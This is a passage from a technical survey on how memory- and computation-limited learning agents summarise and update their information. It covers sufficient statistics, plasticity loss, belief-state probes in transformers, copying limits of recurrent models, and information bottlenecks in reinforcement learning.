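An agent can also accept approximate updates. It can keep only its current estimate and, after each observation, move it a little in the direction of the score, which is the rate at which the log-probability of the observation changes as the parameters change. *A New Look at the Classical Estimation Problem* (2026) notes that the score exists for any smooth model, whereas few models have a fixed sufficient statistic. Neural networks usually learn this way, and each step generally loses some information about past data.

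### A summary depends on its theory

A sufficient statistic is sufficient only if the model is right. Suppose a coin lands heads 500 times and then tails 500 times. An agent that stores only the counts of heads and tails ends up with the same counts as it would for a fair coin that landed heads half the time. If it later suspects that someone switched the coin halfway through, it can't confirm this from the counts, while an agent that stored the full history could check immediately.

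A little redundancy would help. The agent could keep ten counters, each recording the number of heads in a block of 100 tosses. These take about 70 bits, compared with 10 for a single total and 1,000 for the full sequence. If the coin never changes, the block counts provide no more information about its bias than the total does. But they would let the agent detect the switch and estimate the new coin's bias from the last five blocks.

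### Keeping old information and absorbing new

Kumar and colleagues divide the information that a limited agent loses into two parts. Forgetting is the loss of useful information that was in the previous state but is in neither the new state nor the latest observation. Implasticity is the failure to store useful information from the latest observation. For an agent that only predicts, and whose states and observations have settled into a stable statistical pattern, the average loss per prediction is

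$$\underbrace{I(O_{t+1:\infty};X_{t-1}\mid X_t,O_t)}_{\text{forgetting}}+\underbrace{I(O_{t+1:\infty};O_t\mid X_t)}_{\text{implasticity}},$$

where $O_{t+1:\infty}$ is the sequence of all future observations. Both terms count only information about the future.

Their worked example is an AR(1) process, a quantity that drifts at random but tends to return towards zero:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\eta\,\theta_t+V_{t+1},\qquad O_{t+1}=\theta_t+W_{t+1}.$$

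The random drift $V_{t+1}$ has variance $1-\eta^2$, which keeps the variance of $\theta$ at 1, and the measurement noise $W_{t+1}$ has variance $\sigma^2$. The agent keeps a single number and updates it by

$$X_{t+1}=X_t+\alpha(O_{t+1}-X_t)+Q_{t+1}.$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the agent moves its state towards each observation. $Q_{t+1}$ is the rounding error from storing the state in limited memory. Kumar and colleagues model this error as random noise.

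Without rounding, this agent would forget nothing, because the new state and the latest observation together determine the old state. With rounding, a larger step size generally increases forgetting and reduces implasticity. The best step size depends on how quickly the quantity drifts. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives a best step size of about 0.59 for $\eta=0.9$ and 0.25 for $\eta=0.99$. Slower drift keeps old observations useful for longer, so the agent should average over more of them.

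When an agent's state is limited to a fixed number of bits, the best step size does not depend on that number. With the best step size and no rounding, the state contains everything in the history that helps predict the next observation, so a limited agent should calculate the same number and store it less precisely. If the size of the rounding error is fixed instead, larger errors call for larger steps, partly because larger steps make old rounding errors fade faster.

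Capacity does affect accuracy. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, study a similar problem in which each observation measures the quantity's current value. The lowest mean squared error with $C$ bits is

$$M+4^{-C}(S-M),$$

where $S$ is the variance of the quantity and $M$ is the error of a full-history agent. With $\eta=0.9$ and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, this gives:

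| Capacity in bits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 1.000 | 0.352 | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.140 | 0.136 |

Each extra bit removes three quarters of the avoidable error. Updating step by step adds no penalty here, unlike in the delayed-report example, where the agent had to store every bit it would need later. The formula limits the average information in the state, which is looser than a hard limit on memory.

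An agent that tracks several quantities has to divide its capacity among them. Suppose three quantities receive random shocks of the same size and have the same measurement noise, but retain 99%, 95% and 90% of their value, respectively, from one step to the next. By Wen and colleagues' method, an agent with 2 bits of capacity should give about 1.6 bits to the first, 0.4 to the second and none to the third. It does better to ignore the third quantity than to track all three roughly. The third becomes worth tracking only when the agent's total capacity exceeds about 2.2 bits.

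Both analyses assume the agent knows how fast each quantity drifts. An agent that has to learn this can adjust its step size as it goes, but then has to store several extra numbers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't count the capacity these numbers take up.

### Changing theories as seldom as possible

Some updates replace a theory instead of adjusting its parameters. The philosopher Kevin Kelly proved that an agent can limit such replacements by preferring the simplest theory consistent with the data. He counts retractions, or times when the agent withdraws an earlier answer.

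Suppose an agent wants to know how many kinds of fault a machine can have. Each kind will eventually appear, but there is no limit on how long that might take. The simplest theory is that the machine has only the kinds seen so far. If there are three kinds, an agent that always accepts this theory retracts its answer three times.

No agent that is certain to reach the truth eventually can guarantee fewer retractions. The machine could run smoothly until the agent concludes that it has no faults, which the agent must do at some point in case that is true. The first fault could then appear, followed by another long quiet period, and so on. An agent that concludes after one fault that there are three can do worse, because a long enough quiet period must bring it back to one. The other two faults can still appear later, for a total of four retractions.

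*Causal Conclusions that Flip Repeatedly and Their Justification* (2012) extends the argument to programs that infer causes from data. These programs can repeatedly reverse their conclusions as data accumulate, and no method that is sure to reach the truth can avoid this. In simulations, two programs came close to the fewest possible retractions, while a third made more because it used shortcuts to save computation. The paper also recommends waiting for more data when the competing theories are equally simple.

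Kelly's guarantee covers the worst case. An agent that starts by assuming three faults and happens to be right never retracts. If three-fault machines are common, a Bayesian agent, which starts from prior probabilities, may do better on average with that guess. The theorem also counts all retractions equally, although changing one number may take an agent far less work than rebuilding its whole model.

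The theorem also doesn't make the simplest theory more likely to be true. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports Kelly's claim that his justification of Occam's razor may be the only one that isn't circular, but concludes that serious difficulties remain. Kelly also measures simplicity differently from the Occam bound, which uses description length. By Kelly's measure, a theory with 1,000,000 kinds of fault is more complex than one with 731,206, even though the number 1,000,000 has a shorter description.

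### Changing one part of a model

When the world changes, how a model is organised can matter more than its size. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) argue that a model adapts faster if its parts match the separate causes. In their example, rain causes people to open umbrellas.

Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and people open umbrellas on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. A causal model stores these three numbers. A reversed model can describe the same data with the overall chance of seeing umbrellas and the chance of rain with and without them. If the weather changes so that it rains on 60% of days, the causal model has to change one number and the reversed model has to change all three:

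| Model | Number stored | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Chance of rain | 20% | 60% |
| Causal | Chance of umbrellas if it rains | 90% | 90% |
| Causal | Chance of umbrellas if it is dry | 10% | 10% |
| Reversed | Chance of umbrellas | 26% | 58% |
| Reversed | Chance of rain if there are umbrellas | 69% | 93% |
| Reversed | Chance of rain if there are none | 3% | 14% |

If the cause and the effect each have $N$ possible values, the causal model and the reversed model both have $N^2-1$ free parameters. After a change in the cause, only $N-1$ parameters have to change in the causal model, while all of them may have to change in the reversed one. With $N=10$, that is 9 parameters compared with up to 99. Bengio and colleagues tested this case in 10,000 runs with artificial data. The causal model adapted faster. The gap was largest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and the two models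 eventually did equally well.

A later study that Bengio co-wrote showed that counting parameters is not enough. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, used a standard bound for stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each example. After $T$ examples, the expected error is at most

$$\frac{\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2/c+cB^2}{2\sqrt T},$$

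where $\theta_0$ is the starting set of parameters, $\theta_*$ the best set after the change, $c$ a constant that sets the step size and $B$ a limit on the size of the gradient. The bound depends on how far the parameters have to move in total, which may be a long way even if only a few of them change.

If the cause changes, this distance is still smaller for the causal model. Le Priol and colleagues prove that the squared distance is at least $K$ times as large for the reversed model, where $K$ is the number of values each variable can take. The reversed model can be closer if something changes the effect directly, as when a shop hands out umbrellas whatever the weather. The causal model then still has fewer parameters to change (with $K=20$, 380 of its 399, compared with all 399 for the reversed model). But in simulations with one common way of generating the data, the reversed model started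 closer to its target and adapted faster.

The causal model gained more speed after changes in the cause than it lost after changes in the effect, so it was faster on average over an equal mix of the two. With a second way of generating the data, it had only a slight advantage when the cause changed, and neither model was consistently faster when the effect changed. Organising a model by causes is therefore likely to speed up updating if causes change more often than effects, but it doesn't guarantee this.

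### Networks that stop learning

Some simple representations make updating harder. The rank of a layer in a neural network is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can vary. A layer whose 500 units all rise and fall together has a rank of 1. In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Aviral Kumar, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues trained networks to estimate action values using targets based partly on the networks' own estimates. Effective rank, which ignores directions with very little variation, often fell as training continued, and performance tended to fall with it.

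Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) studied longer sequences of tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of photograph, then two others, and so on for thousands of tasks. With standard training, the network gradually became worse at learning new tasks, until it did no better than a shallow network. As this happened, the effective rank of its representations fell, its weights grew and more of its units stopped responding. The network kept learning if the training method continually reset a small fraction of its less-used units to random values.

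Low rank might block learning because gradient descent can leave duplicate or inactive units stuck. If two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, ordinary gradient descent changes both by the same amount, so they stay identical. A unit that outputs zero for every input may get no gradient at all. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) analyse both cases in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*. They conclude that low-rank representations and a bias towards simplicity can help a network generalise when its data stay the same, but contribute to its loss of plasticity when the data change.

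Other experiments weaken the case for rank as an explanation. In *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022), Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues found a direct link between effective rank and performance only in restricted settings, and the link disappeared when they varied the training settings more widely. In *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023), Lyle, Zheng and colleagues found that networks can lose plasticity without having many inactive units. They attribute much of the lost plasticity to changes in the curvature of the training error with respect to the weights. Low rank is a warning sign, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main cause.

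### Corrections that spread

A compact model can also make it hard to correct one prediction without changing others. Suppose an agent predicts the reward in eight situations, each described by three yes-or-no features. A table stores eight separate predictions, while a compact model stores four numbers: a base value and one weight for each feature. To make a prediction, the compact model starts with the base value, then adds a feature's weight for a yes and subtracts it for a no.

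Now suppose the reward falls by 8 in one situation and stays the same in the others. Only one entry in the table has to change. If the compact model corrects its prediction for that situation in a single gradient step, its predictions also fall by 4 in the three situations that differ from it in one feature and rise by 4 in the situation that differs in all three. If the old predictions were right, those four predictions are now wrong, and no choice of the model's four numbers can fit all eight new rewards.

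If the effect of one feature changes instead, the rewards change in all eight situations. An agent using the table must then relearn every entry, while one using the compact model can work out the new weights from four well-chosen observations. Sharing parameters speeds up learning when the situations change together but hinders it when only one changes.

Simplicity therefore helps updating most when a model has few parts and each can change without disturbing the rest. Having few parameters or a low rank doesn't ensure that the parts can change independently, and compression can make updating harder by merging things that later change separately. An agent that expects its theory to fail has a reason to keep some records that its present theory doesn't need, like the block counts for the coin.

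## Experiments with agents whose memory is limited

An agent that keeps extra records in case its theory fails has less memory for everything else. In *Memory Allocation in Resource-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Tamborski and Abel (2025) gave agents a fixed amount of memory and measured how much the way they divided it affected their performance.

### Dividing memory between a model and a plan

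The first agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out sequences of actions in a model and records the states it reaches in a tree. The agent has 500 units of memory. Each unit holds either a node of the tree or one transition (a state, an action, a reward and the next state), and the stored transitions make up the model. The agent sees a stream of recorded transitions once, keeps a random selection that fits in the model's share of memory, and then plans once from the starting state.

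The task is a small grid world with four goals worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the more valuable goals are further away. Each step subtracts 0.01, so the best possible total is 0.65, and an agent that reaches no goal in 100 steps gets −1. An agent can't plan as far as a goal if its tree is too small, and it doesn't remember the way if its model is too small. Averaged over 20 runs, returns peaked when the tree and the model had roughly 250 units each, but an agent whose data came only from random wandering got the minimum return however the units were split.

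The even split is largely due to the set-up. The best goal is only 15 steps away, so a wide range of splits did about equally well when the data contained only routes to goals. When Tamborski and Abel mixed in random transitions, the agent wasted memory on useless ones because it randomly chose which to keep. An agent that could recognise the useful transitions would need a much smaller model.

Their second experiment used a form of DQN that adds the estimates of two networks. A permanent network learns what different tasks have in common, and a transient one learns the current task. The agent moves around an endless grid collecting objects. Green objects are always worth 0.1. Red and blue objects are worth −1 and 2, and they swap values every 150,000 steps. The 500 units now consist of 448 hidden units in the networks and a buffer of 52 recent experiences.

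Dividing the hidden units evenly between the networks, as the method's inventors had done, earned about 0.2 per step. Giving the permanent network only 10 per cent of them earned about 0.3. Removing it altogether earned slightly less than that, but the difference was within the margin of error over 30 runs. The permanent network probably needed so few hidden units because little stays the same when the two most important objects swap values.

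With the inventors' original networks and a buffer of 8,000 experiences, agents earned about 0.3 with every split, so the small agent with the best split almost matched an agent with nearly 18 times as many units. The small agent also recovered faster after each swap, because outdated experiences soon dropped out of its small buffer. The comparison is rough because a hidden unit and a stored experience, which includes an image, count as equal amounts of memory.

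### Paying for each decision

*Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* limits computation by subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each decision an agent makes. This penalty equals the average reward per decision of a fully trained DQN agent, so an agent that matched DQN's score and decided as often would have a net reward of zero. A standard DQN agent playing an Atari game makes 12 decisions per second of play. The penalized agent chooses both an action and how long to repeat it, so it can make as few as 1.5 decisions per second.

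Across 46 games, the penalized agent made an average of 3.6 decisions per second. It made decisions more often when timing mattered. In Pong, it made more just before the ball reached its paddle, and in Breakout, it made fewer while the ball was trapped behind the wall of blocks. Its game score, before subtracting the penalty, was higher than DQN's in 75% of the games. Its worst result relative to DQN was in Demon Attack, where it scored 30% lower.

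The charged agent's higher scores may partly reflect its having seen more of each game, so they don't show that thinking less improves play. Both agents trained for 40 million decisions, but the charged agent repeated its actions for longer and so saw between 1.3 and 6.7 times as many frames of each game. The paper finds that the games with the largest savings in decisions were not the ones with the largest gains in score, which suggests that the extra frames don't fully explain the higher scores. The charged agent's advantage was smaller in two other comparisons. One used a DQN agent fixed at four decisions per second, and the other used Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, with and without the charge.

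| Comparison | Games in which the charged agent scored higher | Average score, charged agent and baseline (human = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DQN at 12 decisions per second | 75% | 233 and 189 |
| DQN at 4 decisions per second | 61% | 225 and 202 |
| Rainbow | 57% | Not given |

A higher penalty per decision made agents decide less often. Their scores barely dropped in Pong but fell in Breakout and Asterix. The paper counts decisions rather than energy or time, and the penalized agent's network is no smaller than DQN's. The experiment is therefore evidence for using less computation per second of play, but not for keeping a smaller agent state.

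### Belief states in networks trained for reward

In these experiments the designers chose what the memory was for, whereas a recurrent network has to learn what to keep. Ordinary training does not explicitly require it to compute a belief state, the summary recommended in classical planning theory. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether networks compute one anyway. They trained five kinds of recurrent network by Q-learning in environments where they could calculate or approximate the true belief state. During training, they repeatedly estimated the mutual information between the belief state and the network's own state, using a second network that learned to distinguish matching pairs of the two from mismatched ones.

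One environment was a T-maze with a corridor of length 50. The belief state there is the agent's position and the direction on the sign, because nothing is random after the start. These have 102 combinations, so the belief state holds at most $\log_2 102\approx6.67$ bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the highest return. Across networks and stages of training, the correlation between information and return was 0.82, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 in the other environments.

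The networks kept far more than the one bit needed to act well in the T-maze, probably because Q-learning estimates values as well as choosing actions. With the discount factor of 0.98 used here, a treasure worth 4 at the junction is worth only about 1.5 at the start of the corridor, so an agent needs its position to estimate those values correctly.

The networks also learned to ignore some irrelevant information. Lambrechts and colleagues added quantities that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. During training, the networks came to hold less information about these quantities and more about the maze. But with four irrelevant quantities, the network still held more information about them than about the maze.

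These correlations don't show that a better belief state causes a higher return, since better training could improve both. Networks trained for reward also don't always keep an accessible belief state. *SkyNet* (2026) examined agents playing a card game. The number of face-down cards was easy to recover from every agent's internal state, but no information about the identities of those cards could be recovered from the baseline agent. Extra training objectives made some of this information weakly recoverable.

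### What a probe can and cannot show

*SkyNet* used a probe, which is a simple model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used probes to look for belief states in small transformers. They generated sequences of symbols from processes with three to five hidden states and trained each transformer only to predict the next symbol. For every input they calculated the correct belief state $b$, a list of probabilities, and recorded the activations $a$. Linear regression then found the matrix $W$ and the constants $c$ that made

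$$b\approx Wa+c$$

as accurate as possible.

For one process with three hidden states, the true belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The probe recovered the same fractal from 64 activations, even when Shai and colleagues fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states so that these no longer matched the inputs, the probe's predictions collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

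A second process shows why a network trained to predict one symbol ahead might track more than the next symbol. It produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the network has to remember it to predict the third. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of different belief states. Distances between the true belief states accounted for 95% of the variation ($R^2=0.95$), while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31%. They found this structure only when they combined the activations of all layers.

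A successful probe doesn't prove that a network represents belief states. In the fractal example, each next-symbol prediction corresponds to exactly one belief state, and a linear formula converts one to the other, so the probe would work equally well if the network represented only its prediction. A failed probe isn't conclusive either. Shai and colleagues describe a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit process perfectly, although a linear probe can't find the belief states in it. The hidden cards that the probe missed in *SkyNet* might likewise be present in a nonlinear form.

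In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes, most of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in the training data. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Probes trained on later activations recovered the belief states, and the best $R^2$ for each combination of model and process ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

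Controls in the same study show that a high probe score can be weak evidence. Balcells and colleagues also used sequences in which each letter was independent or depended only on the one before. For three of the four families of process, probes could still recover surprisingly accurate belief states from the activations if the target was calculated from recent letters. Activations contain a lot of information about recent input, and a regression can combine it into a belief state that the network never uses. The real sequences did better than these controls for most processes, which is stronger evidence than the raw score.

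To test whether the models use the belief state, Balcells and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that encoded the current belief state with the code for a different one at the last ten positions. The model's prediction moved towards the one that the new belief state implied, and inserting a random belief state did not have this effect. However, a belief state includes a next-letter prediction, and changing that part alone might explain the result. The study does not establish whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions.

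The models' predictions were also less impressive than the probe scores. Predictions from Qwen3.5-9B, the model studied most closely, were typically about as accurate as the best prediction based on only the last three to five letters.

### A summary inside a full history

A transformer can hold a belief state in its activations without having replaced its history with a summary. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) works out how small transformers compute the belief state. Exact updating multiplies the effects of successive symbols, one step at a time. An attention layer instead adds up a separate contribution from each earlier symbol, and later parts of the network turn the sum into something close to the correct belief state. In one trained network, the weight on a symbol fell by about 45% with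 each step into the past, so a symbol five steps back counted for about 5% as much as the latest.

The transformer repeats this calculation at every position and keeps its cache of past symbols throughout. These experiments are therefore evidence that networks learn to compute useful summaries, but not that they can work without the history.

A recurrent network has to rely on its summary, and some summaries are easy to maintain. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a linear update can reproduce the belief state exactly if the hidden state changes without randomness. The tiger problem is a simple case because the tiger never moves, so a running count of growls is enough and the network only has to learn addition.

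### Why copying defeats a fixed state

Suppose a model reads $n$ symbols from an alphabet of size $D$ and must then repeat them. As with the delayed reports, each of the $D^n$ possible sequences needs its own state, which takes

$$n\log_2D\ \text{bits}.$$

To copy any sequence of 300 letters from an alphabet of 26, a model needs a state of about 1,410 bits. If all sequences are equally likely, a model whose state is one bit too small can copy at most half of them, and one whose state is ten bits too small can copy at most one in 1,024.

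Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove this limit in *Repeat After Me* for every model with a fixed-size state, including recurrent networks and state-space models (a newer kind of recurrent model that trains efficiently on long sequences). They also construct a two-layer transformer that copies by lookup. It finds where the last few symbols it wrote occur in the input, then writes the symbol that follows them there.

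The method fails if the same run of symbols occurs twice. With 1,000 random letters, the chance that any run of six repeats is less than about 0.3%. The counting argument still applies to the transformer, because its cache grows with the input. The memory it needs is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba, a state-space model, with about 160 million parameters each. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. An LSTM, an older recurrent network, never learned to copy strings that long. In another test, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. Beyond that length, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

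Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain these failures. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A 300-letter string needs less than a twentieth of those bits. The fixed-state models probably didn't learn a way of storing the strings that worked at other lengths.

The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave language models a phone book and asked for one person's number. Pythia, a family of transformers, did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text. A model can predict text well on average and still have poor recall, because most words can be predicted without looking anything up.

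Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues found in *Zoology* (2023) that recall accounted for most of the gap in text prediction between transformers and an earlier group of efficient models. A follow-up, *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024), showed that enlarging a model's state can improve recall but uses more memory.

Linear attention makes the reason for this trade-off easy to see. Instead of caching each key $k_t$ and value $v_t$ separately, its basic version adds their product to a matrix of fixed size:

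$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}.$$

The model looks up a value by multiplying $S_t$ by a query. If all keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, using one of them as the query returns exactly the value stored with it. But a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 such keys. With more keys than that, each result contains traces of other values. If the keys point in random directions, this interference is already about as large as the correct value when the matrix holds 128 pairs.

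### Models that combine both kinds of memory

Many designers now use fixed-size memory in most layers and keep full attention in a few. Some recent models show the range:

| Model | Released | Layers with full attention | Other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 1 in 8 | Linear attention |
| Kimi Linear | October 2025 | About 1 in 4 | Linear attention |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | 1 in 4 | Linear attention |
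| MiMo-V2.5 | 2026 | 9 of 48 | Window of recent tokens |
| MiniMax M2.5 | February 2026 | All 62 | None |

If only a quarter of the layers cache every token, the cache grows about a quarter as fast. Moonshot AI, which developed Kimi Linear, reports that the model shrinks the cache by up to 75% and generates text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens. It also reports that Kimi Linear did better than a full-attention model with the same training. The few full-attention layers can still look up exact details anywhere in the text, which a purely recurrent model can't do reliably.

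MiniMax used linear attention in most layers of MiniMax-01 but returned to full attention for M2, the predecessor of M2.5. Its engineers said that their hybrid models had matched full attention on standard benchmarks, but that larger hybrids were clearly worse at multi-step reasoning.

Each company reported on its own models, which differed in design, size and tests, so their accounts don't settle how many full-attention layers a model needs. But MiniMax's experience suggests that simple recall tests can miss what a hybrid loses. Designers are also trying other combinations. For example, *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) adds an exact memory to store information the recurrent state loses.

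None of these hybrids has a fixed-size agent state, because their full-attention layers still cache every token.

### When a fixed state is enough

Whether a fixed state is enough depends on how many different pasts the agent will have to tell apart later. In the T-maze the number is two, and the tiger agent needs seven values of its count. Neither number grows with the length of the corridor or the time spent listening, so a recurrent network with a fixed state can do well in tasks like these if training finds the right summary.

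Exact recall leaves an agent little room to compress when any detail might matter later. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 random seven-digit phone numbers and must then give one of them. If it knows whose number it needs before reading, it has to store only that number, which takes about 23 bits. If it finds out afterwards, it has to store all 1,000, which takes about 23,000 bits, even though the answer is just as short.

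How much a too-small state hurts an agent also depends on how much the agent has to recall at once. With half the necessary bits, the agent could store 500 of the numbers and answer about half of all requests correctly, but it would have practically no chance of reciting the whole list. Jelassi and colleagues counted a copy as correct only if every letter was right, which makes failure look sudden. When they scored each letter separately, the fixed-state models' progress during training looked much more gradual. An agent with a fixed state may therefore lose little if it only occasionally needs an old detail, but to reproduce long passages exactly it would need memory that grows with their length.

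## Experiments on simplicity and generalisation in trained networks

The fixed-state models that failed to copy long strings had enough capacity to store them. Capacity limits the solutions a network can represent, but training determines which one it learns, so a large network may still learn a simple one. In some experiments, researchers push networks towards simple solutions and test them on new data. In others, they measure the complexity of networks that already generalise well.

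### Charging an agent for information

An agent that trains on a few hundred game levels can memorise them and then fail on new ones. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, tried to prevent this by charging the agent for the information it takes from each observation. An encoder network turns the observation $s$ into a list of random numbers $z$, and the agent chooses its action $a$ from $z$ alone. Training minimises

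$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(a\mid z)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p(z\mid s)\,\|\,q(z)]\big].$$

The first term makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than expected. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the encoder's output for this observation differs from a fixed reference distribution $q(z)$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Averaged over observations, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is at least as large as the mutual information between the observation and the code. If one number in the code has the same variance as the reference, 1, shifting its mean from 0 to 2 adds about 2.9 bits to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

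The random code can make the agent take a bad action that ends the game early, and it makes the agent's value estimates noisier. Igl and colleagues therefore switch the noise off while the agent collects experience and estimates values, but keep it for part of the calculation that updates the policy.

They first tested the method in a grid world with one to three rooms in a row, where the layout changed every episode. The agent with both the penalty and selective noise solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room ones. The other fully trained agents solved less than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. The experiment had no separate test set, but the agent rarely saw the same layout twice, so it could learn only by finding something the layouts had in common.

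In CoinRun, a platform game, the agents trained on 500 levels and then played new ones. To reduce overfitting, all of them already used two standard methods, weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, and random changes to the images. Adding most other methods lowered the score on new levels, while adding the information penalty with selective noise raised it. The experiment used only three random seeds.

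*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a similar penalty to help policies handle changes in a task's physics, and gradually increases the penalty's weight during training. A policy trained this way to balance a pole on a cart worked with physical parameters more than ten times as large as those in training.

A later comparison was much less favourable to Igl and colleagues' method. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate new levels automatically. Each agent trained on 200 levels per game. The scores are averages over all 16 games, relative to a standard learning method called PPO.

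| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| Information penalty with selective noise | 103 | 103 |
| Automatically chosen image changes | 119 | 140 |
| Separate training phases for policy and value | 145 | 152 |
| Raileanu and Fergus's method, IDAAC | 132 | 164 |

The information penalty's score on new levels had a standard deviation of 8.6 over ten runs, so its advantage over PPO may be noise. IDAAC also removes information, but targets one kind. It trains the policy's features so that a second network can't predict from them which of two observations came earlier in an episode. Since levels differ in length, features that encode how much of a level is left tend to be specific to that level. On these games, removing this known source of overfitting worked far better than penalising all information equally.

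### Paying only for surprises

Igl and colleagues' agent pays for each observation separately, even if it could have predicted what it saw. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, limit the information in the whole sequence of observations instead. Their agent uses a model $m$ to predict its next code from the present one and its action. For each step, its reward becomes

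$$\tilde r=r+\lambda\big[\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)-\log\phi(z_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder and $\lambda$ is the price of information. If the model gives the next code a probability of 1/8 and the encoder then produces that code for certain, the agent pays for three bits. If the model had already predicted the code with certainty, the agent pays nothing.

An agent can use less information by staying in predictable situations. In a driving simulation, agents with tighter limits on information overtook fewer cars and kept a greater distance from the car ahead. They used more bits when another car came within 15 metres.

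Eysenbach and colleagues compared several agents on a simulated two-legged robot, with each agent limited to 0.3 bits per observation. Their agent received a reward of 3,562, compared with 1,978 for an agent with a recurrent network and an information penalty, and about 530 for agents that compressed each observation separately. Because all the agents had the same limit, these results don't show that compression itself raises reward. Eysenbach and colleagues say that policies using few bits will often receive less reward on the tasks they train on.

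Compression helped when conditions changed. The compressed agents coped better with missing observations, and a compressed four-legged robot did better than an uncompressed one when its body became heavier or the ground more slippery.

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that an agent acting only on its model's predictions loses at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$ compared with one that keeps observing. $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return and $C$ is the information used in the whole episode, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). The bound is uninformative above about three bits per episode, because it then exceeds $R_{\max}$. With a discount factor of 0.99, even 0.3 bits per observation adds up to 30 bits, so the case for robustness depends on the experiments.

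The closest later test, though not a direct replication, compressed actions instead of observations. In *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023) rewarded agents for action sequences that are easy to compress, such as the repeated movements of walking. One agent measured compressibility with LZ4, an ordinary file-compression program. Another used a transformer that learned to predict the agent's actions.

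Across eight simulated control tasks, the LZ4 agent learned at least as well as SAC, a standard agent, and often better. The agent with the learned predictor produced simpler behaviour, and sometimes held a joint completely still. It earned the most reward per bit in five of the eight tasks, but in the running, walking and hopping tasks it earned only about 75% as much reward as the LZ4 agent. Saanum and colleagues point out that Eysenbach and colleagues' learned model also had lower returns but more reward per bit.

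The LZ4 agent had the highest return at every level of observation noise, but it kept only 28% of its noise-free return on average, compared with 30% for SAC. Its lead under noise could therefore come from its higher return without noise.

Limiting the information available to a teacher can also help an agent generalise. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, trained agents to imitate people playing two Procgen maze games and people using a robot arm to insert pegs into holes. Some of the people could see only part of the scene, such as the area immediately around the player, so they had to search for the goal instead of going straight to it. The agents still saw the full scene, and those that imitated the people who had to search did better on new mazes and new peg shapes.

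The paper bounds how far the imitator falls short of the best policy. One term of the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is the information that the demonstrator uses about the particular task and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Using a quarter of the information would halve this term, as would demonstrating four times as many tasks. But relying less on the details of each task can take more memory, because an agent that searches has to remember where it has already looked. Zisselman and colleagues therefore use networks that process a sequence of observations.

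### Models that predict only reward and value

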